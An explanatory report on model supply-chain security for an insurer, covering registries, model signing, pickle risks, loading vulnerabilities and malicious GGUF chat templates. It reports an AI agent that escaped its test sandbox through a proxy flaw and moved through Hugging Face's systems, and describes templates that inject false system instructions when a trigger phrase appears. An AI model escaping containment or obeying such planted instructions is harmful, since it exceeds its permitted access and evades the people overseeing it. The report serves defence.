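In December 2024, attackers abused the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library, to publish versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. They published these on the Python Package Index, the public site from which most Python users install libraries. The attack did not involve a model repository. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 appeared on 4 and 5 December, and the attackers published two more infected versions on 7 December. The developers had meant 8.3.42 to replace the infected 8.3.41, so some users who updated promptly got the miner a second time. The library had tens of millions of downloads, but it is unclear how many people installed the infected versions.

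A registry that covers only models would not have stopped this attack. The insurer needs to apply the same procedure to code libraries, with exact versions and a proxy in front of the package site. The attackers inserted the miner while the package was being built, so reading the project's public source code would not have revealed it. Each bad version was available for less than a day, so a proxy that held back new releases for a week would never have delivered one. Such a proxy also holds back urgent security fixes, so the security team needs a way to let those through.

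### Delays and workarounds

Copying and scanning a large model during intake can take hours, and the request may wait much longer for a reviewer. Pearcy promises data scientists access "without delays" but gives no timings. Fully reviewing every model also fits badly with how data scientists choose them. They might try ten in an afternoon and keep one, so nine of the ten reviews would be wasted.

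People who find the official route too slow look for another, such as using a personal laptop, copying a folder from a colleague or renting a cloud machine outside the company network. Sonatype, which sells supply chain security tools, calls the results "shadow downloads", and Garrett, in *Hugging Face Security Incident*, warns that they can escape inventories, scans and policies. Sonatype has an interest in making them sound common, and Garrett doesn't say how often they happen.

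Some of these downloads are accidental. Unit 42 found model names in the default settings of open-source projects and in example notebooks, so a data scientist who runs somebody else's code may download a model without choosing it. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to search their own code for model names, including in comments and default values.

The insurer could reduce the temptation to avoid the process by having two levels of approval. Data scientists could try any model on an isolated machine that holds no customer data, after only an identity check and a scan. A model would need the full review before it handled real letters or went into production. This accepts some risk on the test machines, and it works only if they are isolated. According to Antipov's report, the Qwen2 attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, a common way of separating programs,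 and take over the server underneath.

### Why popularity is a poor test

Attackers know that a busy reviewer may approve a model because many people already use it. HiddenLayer considers the fake Privacy Filter's popularity figures almost certainly inflated. Nearly all of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns: 504 used a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and digits.

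Download counts are hard to interpret even when no one has inflated them. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, not people, so an automated system that reloads a model every hour can add thousands to the total. Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads of the fake Qwen2 models did not equal the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

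A minimum number of downloads would therefore be a bad rule for approval. Even a threshold of 100 downloads would exclude nearly everything on the hub, including many legitimate models from small research groups, but would still admit both of these fakes.

### Dependence on one hub

Most organisations that use open models get them from Hugging Face, often indirectly. Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle all offer models from it. A company that compares a Hugging Face model with the copy in a cloud catalogue may therefore be comparing two copies from the same source.

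The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested this dependence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the site. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's log of the attacking AI agent's actions contained more than 17,000 events. The intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

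At first, Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that by the end of the month it was clear the agent ran on OpenAI's models. Willison (2026) describes the incident as an accidental attack by an agent that had escaped its closed-off test environment.

An internal registry would have limited the damage if the intruder had changed public models. The insurer would have kept using its own copies and could have compared their digests with those of the files then on the hub. The registry would not have helped with a model the insurer requested during the attack, because the quarantine machine would have downloaded the altered version, and any digest shown on the hub would probably have matched it.

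The agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, which Willison identifies as JFrog's Artifactory. Companies use the same product to control downloads from Hugging Face. JFrog's notes for the corrected version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A proxy is connected to the internet, and every machine behind it accepts the files it supplies, so an attacker who controls it can both get past the block and replace approved models. The insurer should update its proxy quickly and keep the approved digests somewhere the proxy cannot change them.

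Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was still pending on 4 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, and Fortune (2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying mainly for the company's position at the centre of open-source AI. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

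Huang has promised that the hub will remain open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia is the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, so after the purchase the hub's biggest publisher would own it. This would not necessarily make the hub less safe, and Nvidia's money might pay for better security. The insurer has no say in how the hub's rules, prices or scans change under a new owner, but it can keep copies of every model it relies on on its own machines, with a record of where each came from and who approved it.

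## Verifying model weights with hashes and signatures

A registry helps only if the insurer can confirm that the files its servers load are the ones its reviewer approved. Comparing the files' digests with those in the approval record is enough for this. A signature also identifies the publisher, so the insurer can check who released a file even if it came through a hub or on a colleague's disk.

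The main standard for verifying model weights is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. OMS handles models of any size and format. Version 1.0 of its software came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025).

### How the signing format works

A publisher could sign each file separately, but a user could then combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole folder as one block prevents this, but correcting a line in a configuration file then means signing and distributing the entire block again. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes both problems. OMS avoids them by signing a list of the files:

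1. The software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, for example with the SHA-256 algorithm. It can split very large files and hash the pieces separately.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
3. It puts the manifest in canonical form, meaning a fixed order and layout. Without this step, two lists with the same contents but different spacing would need different signatures.
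4. It signs the manifest, which is tiny compared with the model.
5. It stores the manifest and signature together in a separate file beside the model.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model, because the signature is stored in its own file. The manifest inside that file is an in-toto statement, an open format for signed claims about software. An outer layer holds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

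The signer can leave files out of the signature. Sigstore's *model_signing* software skips Git's own files by default, and an example in its documentation also skips the README file. Those omissions are harmless, but a publisher could exclude the chat template in the same way and still produce a valid signature. Somebody at the insurer should therefore read the list of signed files before relying on the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through templates and other small files that fails if the publisher signs the complete bundle and the user verifies all of it when running the model.

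### Checking a signature before loading

To verify a model, the insurer gives the software the model's folder, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. The software checks that the signature is genuine and comes from that signer. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the signed manifest. In its demonstration, Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted the model's configuration file and repeated the check, which then failed.

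The expected identity matters because anyone can sign a model. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and a check that accepted any valid signature would have passed it. The insurer should take the expected identity from the publisher's website, for the same reason it starts there when looking for the right repository.

A check right after download catches changes made on the hub or in transit. But the files may change later, in the registry or after the insurer's systems copy them to other servers and caches. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends verifying them immediately after download and, ideally, again just before the software loads the model into memory.

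A short gap still remains between checking the model files and loading them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes this gap on a common type of serving platform, where another program that shares the model's storage could change the files after the check. The platform doesn't repeat the check if only the model server restarts. Giving the server read-only access to the files reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

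The same paper proposes that a server should refuse to start if verification cannot finish, including when the signature file is missing or the checking software crashes. This is sensible because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass verification by deleting the signature, but it also lets such an attacker keep the model offline. A setting that only logs a warning may help during a transition, but it does not stop the server from loading an unverified model.

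An attacker could also replace the model with an older version that has a known flaw, since the publisher's signature on that version is still valid. To prevent this, the insurer can require both a valid signature and a digest that matches the one in its approval record.

### An example with a 140 GB model

Suppose the insurer has approved a 140 GB model made up of seven 20 GB weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, so the manifest has ten entries. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, checking the files one after another takes 140 seconds. Seven cores in parallel take 20 seconds, provided the storage can supply 7 GB per second. If it can supply only 2 GB per second, the check takes 70 seconds however many cores the insurer uses.

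Storage speed often limits how fast weights can be verified. In the tests reported in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The test disk read about 130 MB per second, so reading the files back accounted for most of the delay. Verifying a download can therefore add almost no time if the data is hashed as it arrives, but a separate check before loading may be slow on ordinary disks.

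At 1 GB per second, one core needs almost 17 minutes to hash a 1 TB model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the graphics processor and arranging the digests in a tree, so that a change to one part of a model doesn't require rehashing all of it.

Suppose one byte changes in the fourth weight file. That file's digest changes completely, the other nine still match, and verification fails. By comparing the two lists, the insurer can see which file to replace, so it downloads only 20 GB instead of 140. It cannot tell from the digest whether an attacker or a failing disk caused the change. If an attacker edits the manifest to include the new digest, the signature becomes invalid, and signing a new manifest requires a different identity, which the insurer's check rejects.

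If someone instead adds a program called `helper.py` to the folder, all ten signed files still match, but the check should fail because the folder now holds eleven files. The software will catch this only if it compares the full list of files in the folder with the manifest, as the OMS library does. A homemade script that checks only the files listed in the manifest would report success. The Coalition for Secure AI allows users to verify only the files they need, for instance when a repository offers the same weights in two formats. That is reasonable if the loading software can't read the rest of the folder.

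### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

In traditional signing, the publisher creates a private key, guards it for years and shares the matching public key. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malware in the publisher's name. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes this way with GPG, an older encryption tool. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few publishers did, probably because managing keys is laborious and easy to get wrong.

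Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign models without having to keep a key. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training job identifies itself. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity and expires soon after signing. It also records the signature in a public log whose existing entries can't be changed. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The time recorded in the log shows that the certificate was valid when the publisher used it.

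An attacker who breaks in months later finds no key to steal, but one who takes over the publisher's account can obtain a valid certificate and sign anything. Someone has to check the log to discover this, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documentation advises publishers to monitor it for signatures they did not make.

A public log is less suitable for internal models because its entries reveal who signed something and when. OMS also accepts ordinary company certificates and private Sigstore installations. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists offline verification as a feature of the service, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* recommends conventional keys or certificates for systems without internet access. The insurer should therefore test its choice on the isolated machines where it plans to use it.

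### Claims about a model's origin and properties

The Coalition for Secure AI treats a signature as a way of putting a name to a claim, and it distinguishes three kinds:

- An integrity claim gives a model's digest.
- A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model.
- A property claim covers anything else about the model, such as its score on a test.

The insurer's data science team might sign a digest of its letter-sorting model, along with statements that the team fine-tuned an approved base model on letters from 2025 and that the resulting model sorted 96% of test letters correctly. The signature proves that the team made these claims and that nobody has edited them since, but the team might still have used the wrong test letters. The coalition expects users to stop trusting anyone who signs false claims, but users first have to discover that a claim is false.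 Chaudhuri and colleagues were considering running evaluations inside protected hardware so that users would not have to rely on the evaluator's word.

The coalition also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, "Basic Artifact Integrity", a company signs each model as a sealed package, which is enough to detect tampering. Level 2, "Signature Chaining and Lineage", links a model's signature to those of the components it came from. If researchers later find a backdoor in a base model, the company can look up which of its models descend from it.

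At level 3, the claims are detailed and machine-readable, and software enforces rules based on them. The insurer's serving platform might reject any model without a signed test result from the security team. The coalition warns that companies at different levels have to work together. An insurer aiming for level 2 will often find that its base model's publisher has supplied no signature to link to.

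### SLSA and Google's deployment checks

A provenance claim is more credible if the people who built the software can't write it themselves. This is a central idea of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a producer protects and documents its build process. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that an SLSA provenance record lists the build system, the build instructions and settings, and the digests of the components used. For a model, the training run takes the place of the build.

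SLSA grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's internal control over what may run on its production servers. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Binary Authorization's policies require that several people have reviewed the code, that an approved system built the program, and that a tamper-evident record identifies the source code. No single employee can put an unapproved change into production. Google's build service signs these records by default, so developers don't have to remember to.

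This control checks a program's review record as well as the signature on the finished file. If an employee changed the source code without review before the build, the file could still carry a valid signature, but the program would not run because the record would have no review. Google published the approach as SLSA in 2021 and later gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation.

In 2024, Google was extending the method to its models by tying each one to the account that trained it. Chaudhuri and colleagues say this is harder than for ordinary software because training takes a long time and is difficult to isolate. They were exploring whether Google could reconstruct part of the record from logs of which jobs had read which data.

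They also distinguish between the person who trains a model and the person who publishes it. A signature made at upload does not protect the files on their way from the training system to the hub, so they recommend signing as early as possible. On shared machines, they would sign checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Otherwise, an attacker could swap in a corrupted checkpoint, which the training job would load after an interruption. Their signing library leaves this feature off by default because checkpoints can be huge.

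### What a valid signature does not show

A signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before signing, so Google (2025) makes its promise about signed models conditional on a trustworthy training system. SolarWinds itself signed the updates that contained the attackers' malicious code. A provenance record can help investigators later, but a dataset's name and digest don't show which of its examples are poisoned.

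Signatures on files also can't help when the insurer uses a model only through a vendor's online service, because the insurer never has the files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that Sigstore does not cover a model's outputs and proposes signing each output to show which model produced it.

Quantization may be the most common gap. Publishers sign the full-precision weights, while many people run a smaller copy made by someone else. That person can sign the copy, but the signature shows only who produced the file, not whether it is faithful to the original.

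A user could check a converted model by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in the GGUF format and found that none recorded enough information to do this. For about three quarters of them, the original weights and calibration data were available, or at least those of the parent model. But none recorded which compiler and settings were used to build the conversion software. These affect how a computer rounds numbers, so two conversions can produce different files even without tampering.

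Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they recreated one. Once they added a compiler setting and the level of precision the publisher had used for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight on one type of processor and five on another. They also tried to regenerate one model's calibration data, which guides the rounding, from the text its publisher had linked to. None of the 186 regenerated entries matched exactly, and using the new data changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the converted model.

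The results suggest that publishers could enable these checks by disclosing a few more settings and sharing their calibration data. Even an exact match would not prove that a model was safe, because an attacker could prepare the original weights so that ordinary rounding makes the model misbehave. A correct conversion would then reproduce the harmful file exactly.

The insurer can avoid relying on a stranger's conversion by downloading the signed original weights and quantizing them itself. This takes more storage and some skill, but it lets the insurer choose the conversion settings.

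### How widely publishers sign models

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model just before publication, so the signature can't reveal earlier tampering. The catalogue also includes Nvidia's editions of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature on these shows that the files came from Nvidia, but users have to trust Nvidia to have obtained the right weights from the original developer.

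Users download Nvidia's certificate from the same service as the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, so the insurer should save a copy of the certificate, confirm it through another channel and use that copy for later checks.

Nvidia's packaged model servers compare checksums automatically, but its *Model Signature Verification* instructions leave the signature check to the user. The user has to find a 64-character profile number, work out the matching catalogue version, download the model and its signature, and run a separate tool. This verifies a newly downloaded copy, so the insurer must also confirm that the running server uses identical files.

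Other publishers are at an earlier stage. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF worked with Google's model hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that automatically signs models on upload. The OMS software was still labeled "alpha" in its October 2025 release. Sites for ordinary code libraries have moved faster. According to Sigstore, the Python Package Index adopted it in November 2024, and the Java library site Maven Central did so in January 2025.

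There appears to be no recent count of signed models across Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) covers a period before OMS existed. Publishers had signed around 1,240 of the roughly 2 million changes to Hugging Face models in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers could not determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys.

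Maven Central required signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, although more than a quarter of these signatures were invalid. Docker Hub, which distributes packaged software, had a dedicated signing tool but didn't require signatures. Publishers there signed only 1% of versions, but all the signatures were valid. News of major attacks had no visible effect on signing at any of the four sites studied. These results suggest that signing will become common on Hugging Face only if the hub requires it or does it automatically. If regulators approve Nvidia's purchase of the hub, Nvidia, which already signs its own catalogue, will make that decision.

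Until then, most models the insurer downloads will probably lack a signature it can check. The insurer can still sign the approved folder with its own certificate. This signature does not show who trained the model, but it lets every server reject files that the insurer's reviewer did not approve.

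## Prohibited file formats and unsafe loading code

An approved and signed model can still run an attacker's code as soon as a server loads it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends banning the pickle format, which would stop the easiest method, but code can also arrive through a configuration file or a Python program in the model's folder. A chat template can also do harm without running any code on the machine.

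### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Unlike a safetensors file, which holds only data, a pickle file holds instructions. Python's pickle module contains a small interpreter that carries out these instructions one at a time, and the model is whatever the interpreter has built by the end.

Most of the instructions do harmless things, such as create a list or add a number to it. But a model also contains objects that a library defines, such as PyTorch's tensors (grids of numbers), and the interpreter needs the library's functions to rebuild them. Pickle therefore has one instruction that fetches a function by name and another that calls it with values from the file. The interpreter doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models, so a file can name any function Python can find on the machine, including one that passes commands to the operating system.

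Such a command runs while the file loads, with all the permissions of the person loading it. The remaining instructions can then build a working model, so the user may notice nothing. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct method. The file alters one of Python's internal lookup tables, and a later instruction fetches a dangerous function without naming it.

No update will fix this, because pickle is designed to work this way. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Machine learning developers adopted pickle anyway because it comes with Python and can save almost any Python object.

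### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle model. Among the 100 most downloaded, 29 offered only pickle.

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) notes that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the same two years. The 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people load pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of those users may never have loaded the pickle version.

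A newer count by Qin and colleagues is much lower. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues, by contrast, included popular repositories of any age. Together, the studies suggest that most publishers of new models have stopped using pickle, while many older models that people still download depend on it. New models that still use pickle include some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular one has 7.2 million downloads a month.

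A fine-tuned model can also contain a pickle file even when the original developer released the model in safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found such files, which recorded the training settings, in fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The insurer doesn't need these files to run the model, so its reviewer can delete them.

### The main formats compared

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews how five popular frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) save and load models. It examines whether each format stores a complete model or only its weights, and whether it stores code or data.

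A format that holds only weights gives an attacker few opportunities, but the user then needs separate code to define the model's structure, and that code may be unsafe if it comes from a stranger. A format that restores a complete model is more convenient, but the file usually has to control more of what the loading software does. XGBoost largely avoids this problem because all its models have the same basic structure, so a JSON file (plain structured text) can describe one without any code. However, its documentation recommends pickle for users who also need to save the training settings.

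The table compares the formats an insurer is most likely to encounter. PyTorch's weights-only loading is a setting rather than a format, but it changes what a pickle file can do.

| Format | What it stores | What it can execute | What a ban would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | Any function Python can find on the machine | Many older PyTorch and scikit-learn models, unless someone converts them |
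| PyTorch weights-only loading | Weights in a pickle file | A short list of approved functions | Existing PyTorch weights would need conversion |
| Keras (`.keras`) | A model's structure in JSON, and its weights | Python code in "Lambda" layers if safe mode is off; more in versions with flaws | Users would have to exchange weights and supply the structure separately |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of calculations, weights and optional files | TensorFlow operations, some of which can reach files and networks | TensorFlow's own format for deployment, including outside Python |
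| ONNX | A graph of calculations and weights | A limited set of operations, which outside libraries can extend | A common way to move finished models between frameworks |
| skops | A scikit-learn model described in JSON | Functions of types that skops or the user trusts; more in versions with flaws | An alternative to pickle that keeps the original scikit-learn object |
| safetensors | Weights and a short description | Nothing known | The format in which developers release many leading open models |
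| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | Template logic, in a restricted engine | Most models people run locally with llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama |

SavedModel is the hardest of these formats to classify as safe or unsafe. The Coalition for Secure AI lists it as safe, but TensorFlow's developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used SavedModel or ONNX, so the insurer could reasonably deal with pickle first.

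Weights-only loading is the easiest improvement for a company with many PyTorch files, and PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6. But when Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that weights-only loading would reject.

Some libraries turn off weights-only loading so that their models will open. One of the rejected models finds names of people and places in English text and had over a million downloads. Users load it through the flair library, which explicitly disables this protection. A data scientist at the insurer could therefore have the latest version of PyTorch, never change the setting, and still load the file without any restriction.

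### Six vulnerabilities in Keras and skops

Keras and skops both describe models in JSON, which cannot run code by itself. Digregorio and colleagues manually reviewed both projects' source code to check whether this made loading safe. They found six vulnerabilities, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code.

A Keras file lists the model's layers by name, and Keras turns each name into a Python object. In the first vulnerability (CVE-2025-1550), Keras also accepted the name of an ordinary Python function and called it as if it were a layer. The developers responded in version 3.9 by accepting only names from trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

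The researchers then searched Keras's own functions for one an attacker could use, and found one that turned off safe mode, the setting that is supposed to block embedded code. A malicious file could call this function, then load a second model without the protection. The developers narrowed the list of permitted names again.

The third Keras vulnerability (CVE-2025-9905) was simpler to exploit, because an attacker only had to put malicious code in a model file saved in Keras's older HDF5 format. Keras still opens these files, but it ignored safe mode for them without warning the user.

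skops asks the user to approve any unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. In two of its vulnerabilities, the name that skops checked was different from the one it used. A file could ask the user to approve something as innocent as Python's whole-number type and then call a different function. In the remaining one, a feature that writes model cards opened any file that wasn't a ZIP archive with joblib, a pickle-based library, and again gave no warning. An attacker could therefore name a pickle file `.skops` and have it treated as a pickle. Version 0.12.0 fixed the first two skops flaws, and version 0.13.0 fixed the third.

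When the researchers reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team marked it as infeasible to fix. The team wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and suggested that the name might be poor. It also said that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. The team did not claim to speak for the Keras developers, who fixed the problem in version 3.11.3. Safe mode is still worth leaving on, but the insurer shouldn't rely on it to open a stranger's model, even though the researchers' survey respondents found the setting reassuring.

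Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee security. Security depends on how much a file can make the loading software do and how well the software checks the file's instructions. Their evidence is good for formats that rebuild complete models from names in the file. It is weaker for safetensors, which they did not test because it was outside the official documentation they reviewed. A safetensors loader does not look up functions, so an attacker would need to find a different kind of mistake in it.

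A ban on pickle is still useful despite these findings. Pickle runs code by design, while the flaws in Keras and skops were mistakes that updates removed. Kellas and colleagues also report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. The updates only help people who install them, and after Keras 3.9 came out, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases.

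### Code in the model's folder

Some models need extra Python code to run because their designers invented a component that the standard libraries lack. The publisher puts this code in the repository, and Hugging Face's libraries run it only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then runs with the user's permissions, whatever format the weights are in.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. A ban would therefore leave most models available, but it would hurt most when a new design appears, since the standard libraries may not support the design yet. New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when the Llama 4 and Qwen 3 families came out.

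The same researchers ran the code-checking tool Semgrep on the programs that could run during loading. On Hugging Face, the most common type of weakness it reported was unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle. So a repository may offer its weights in safetensors and still include a program that opens a pickle file. Tools like Semgrep raise false alarms, but a reviewer who checks only file extensions could miss the problem.

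Siddiq and colleagues also reviewed about 600 developer discussions of the setting. Many developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata, or confused it with choosing a version. Others disliked running strangers' code and copied or edited the files by hand to avoid it. The insurer's best solution is often to wait until the standard library supports the model. If it can't wait, someone has to read the code, and the insurer then has to load exactly the version that person read.

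### When the setting fails

Several flaws reported in 2026 let a repository run code even though the user had refused permission. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372). A single entry in a model's configuration file could name a second repository, and the library would download and run that repository's code. The user saw no warning, and the model's own repository contained no code for a reviewer to find.

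The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 until the fix in 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. It affected only machines with the optional `kernels` package. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but the remedy is still to upgrade. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks. Far fewer machines were at risk, since `kernels` had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Pluto Security argues that the machines at risk included the most valuable targets, because companies install `kernels` on servers with graphics processors.

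Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads. A second flaw in Transformers, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), allowed the configuration of models in one family to override the user's refusal.

Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, all arose because the library checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at a later one. Code that appeared only at the later stage escaped the check. For example, an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads. This would rarely work on a particular victim, but the owner of a popular repository could repeat the change until it caught someone. Pinning the model to one commit prevents this attack because both downloads then fetch the same version.

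Another variant matters more to a company with its own registry, because Diffusers skipped the check when it loaded a model from a local folder. If the insurer had copied a malicious repository into its registry, the library would have run the repository's code without the user's approval. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the code loads, which blocked these bypasses.

Zaban and Shani also reported a related problem in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. After a user agreed to run a repository's code, some parts of the library could fetch a newer version than the one the user had looked at. The library printed a warning but still ran the newer code.

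Besides keeping the setting off, the insurer should remove unneeded programs from approved folders and stop production servers from downloading anything from the hub. Blocking downloads would have stopped the configuration attack on Transformers even on an unpatched server, because the attack's code was in another repository.

### Chat templates and malicious GGUF files

A chat template is a program too, although a very limited one. Software such as llama.cpp runs it in a restricted engine that cannot access the operating system. The template can still change what the model reads, so an attacker can use it to get the model, or a person who trusts the model, to carry out harmful actions that the template cannot perform itself.

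Two attackers using this method published five malicious GGUF models, which were downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün's November 2026 scan of 3.27 million repositories found them. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious by the scan's criteria.

An account called timdedid published three of the models, with 482 downloads between them. Their templates activated when the user's message contained a trigger, which *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) identifies as the phrase "What is". The template then inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This only works if the model controls an agent with command-line access. The insurer's letter-sorting model has no such access, but a programming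 assistant built on the same file might.

The other two models, with 1,946 downloads, were the Mir2k files with the hidden Windows program. The account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November but did not activate the attack until 26 November, so anyone who inspected the first versions would have found ordinary templates.

The program could stay hidden because a GGUF file begins with a list of where each block of weights starts and ends, and the loading software ignores everything outside those ranges. In one of the Mir2k files, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that security tools use to recognise a program.

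Düzgün points out that safetensors closes this hiding place because its loader rejects any file that the listed weights don't fill exactly. The template problem remains, because models with safetensors weights keep the same kind of template in a separate small file, and a company that checks only the weights would miss it.

Templates are short enough to read, so a reviewer can compare a converted model's template with the original developer's and ask about any difference. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged.

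Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick, but the matching file on Ollama was still available that day and showed 173 downloads. Removing a repository also does not delete the copies people already have.

### PickleBall, a way to restrict pickle

If the insurer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it could convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine and delete the original. That works well for plain weights, but not when the library expects a complete Python object. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for such cases.

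PyTorch's weights-only loading applies one short list of permitted functions to all models. PickleBall makes a separate list for each library, since an image recognition model may need functions that a speech model does not. It analyzes the library's source code, starting with the type of model the user expects to load, to identify the other types and functions that a genuine model of that type needs.

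PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If a file references a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall supplies a dummy object and continues loading. It stops the program only if something tries to use the dummy. Harmless leftovers in the file, such as a record of how the model was trained, are therefore less likely to prevent it from loading.

The researchers tested it on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones:

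| Method | Malicious models blocked | Benign models loaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 (79.8%) |

Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the checks typically lengthened loading by less than 2%, so speed is not an obstacle. Of the 51 benign models that PickleBall rejected, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a popular family of image recognition models. Kellas and colleagues attribute these rejections to inconsistent names in the YOLO files, while Qin and colleagues attribute them to the models' use of unusual and sometimes risky functions. If the second explanation is right, better analysis of the library's code may not be enough to make these models safe to load.

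PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is encouraging, but none of those models was designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits could try to combine them in a harmful way, and the researchers leave open whether this is possible. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly. PickleBall would be more practical if library developers produced the lists of permitted functions and published them with each release. Until then, it is better suited to approved exceptions than to everyday use by a small security team.

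### Writing a format rule that can be enforced

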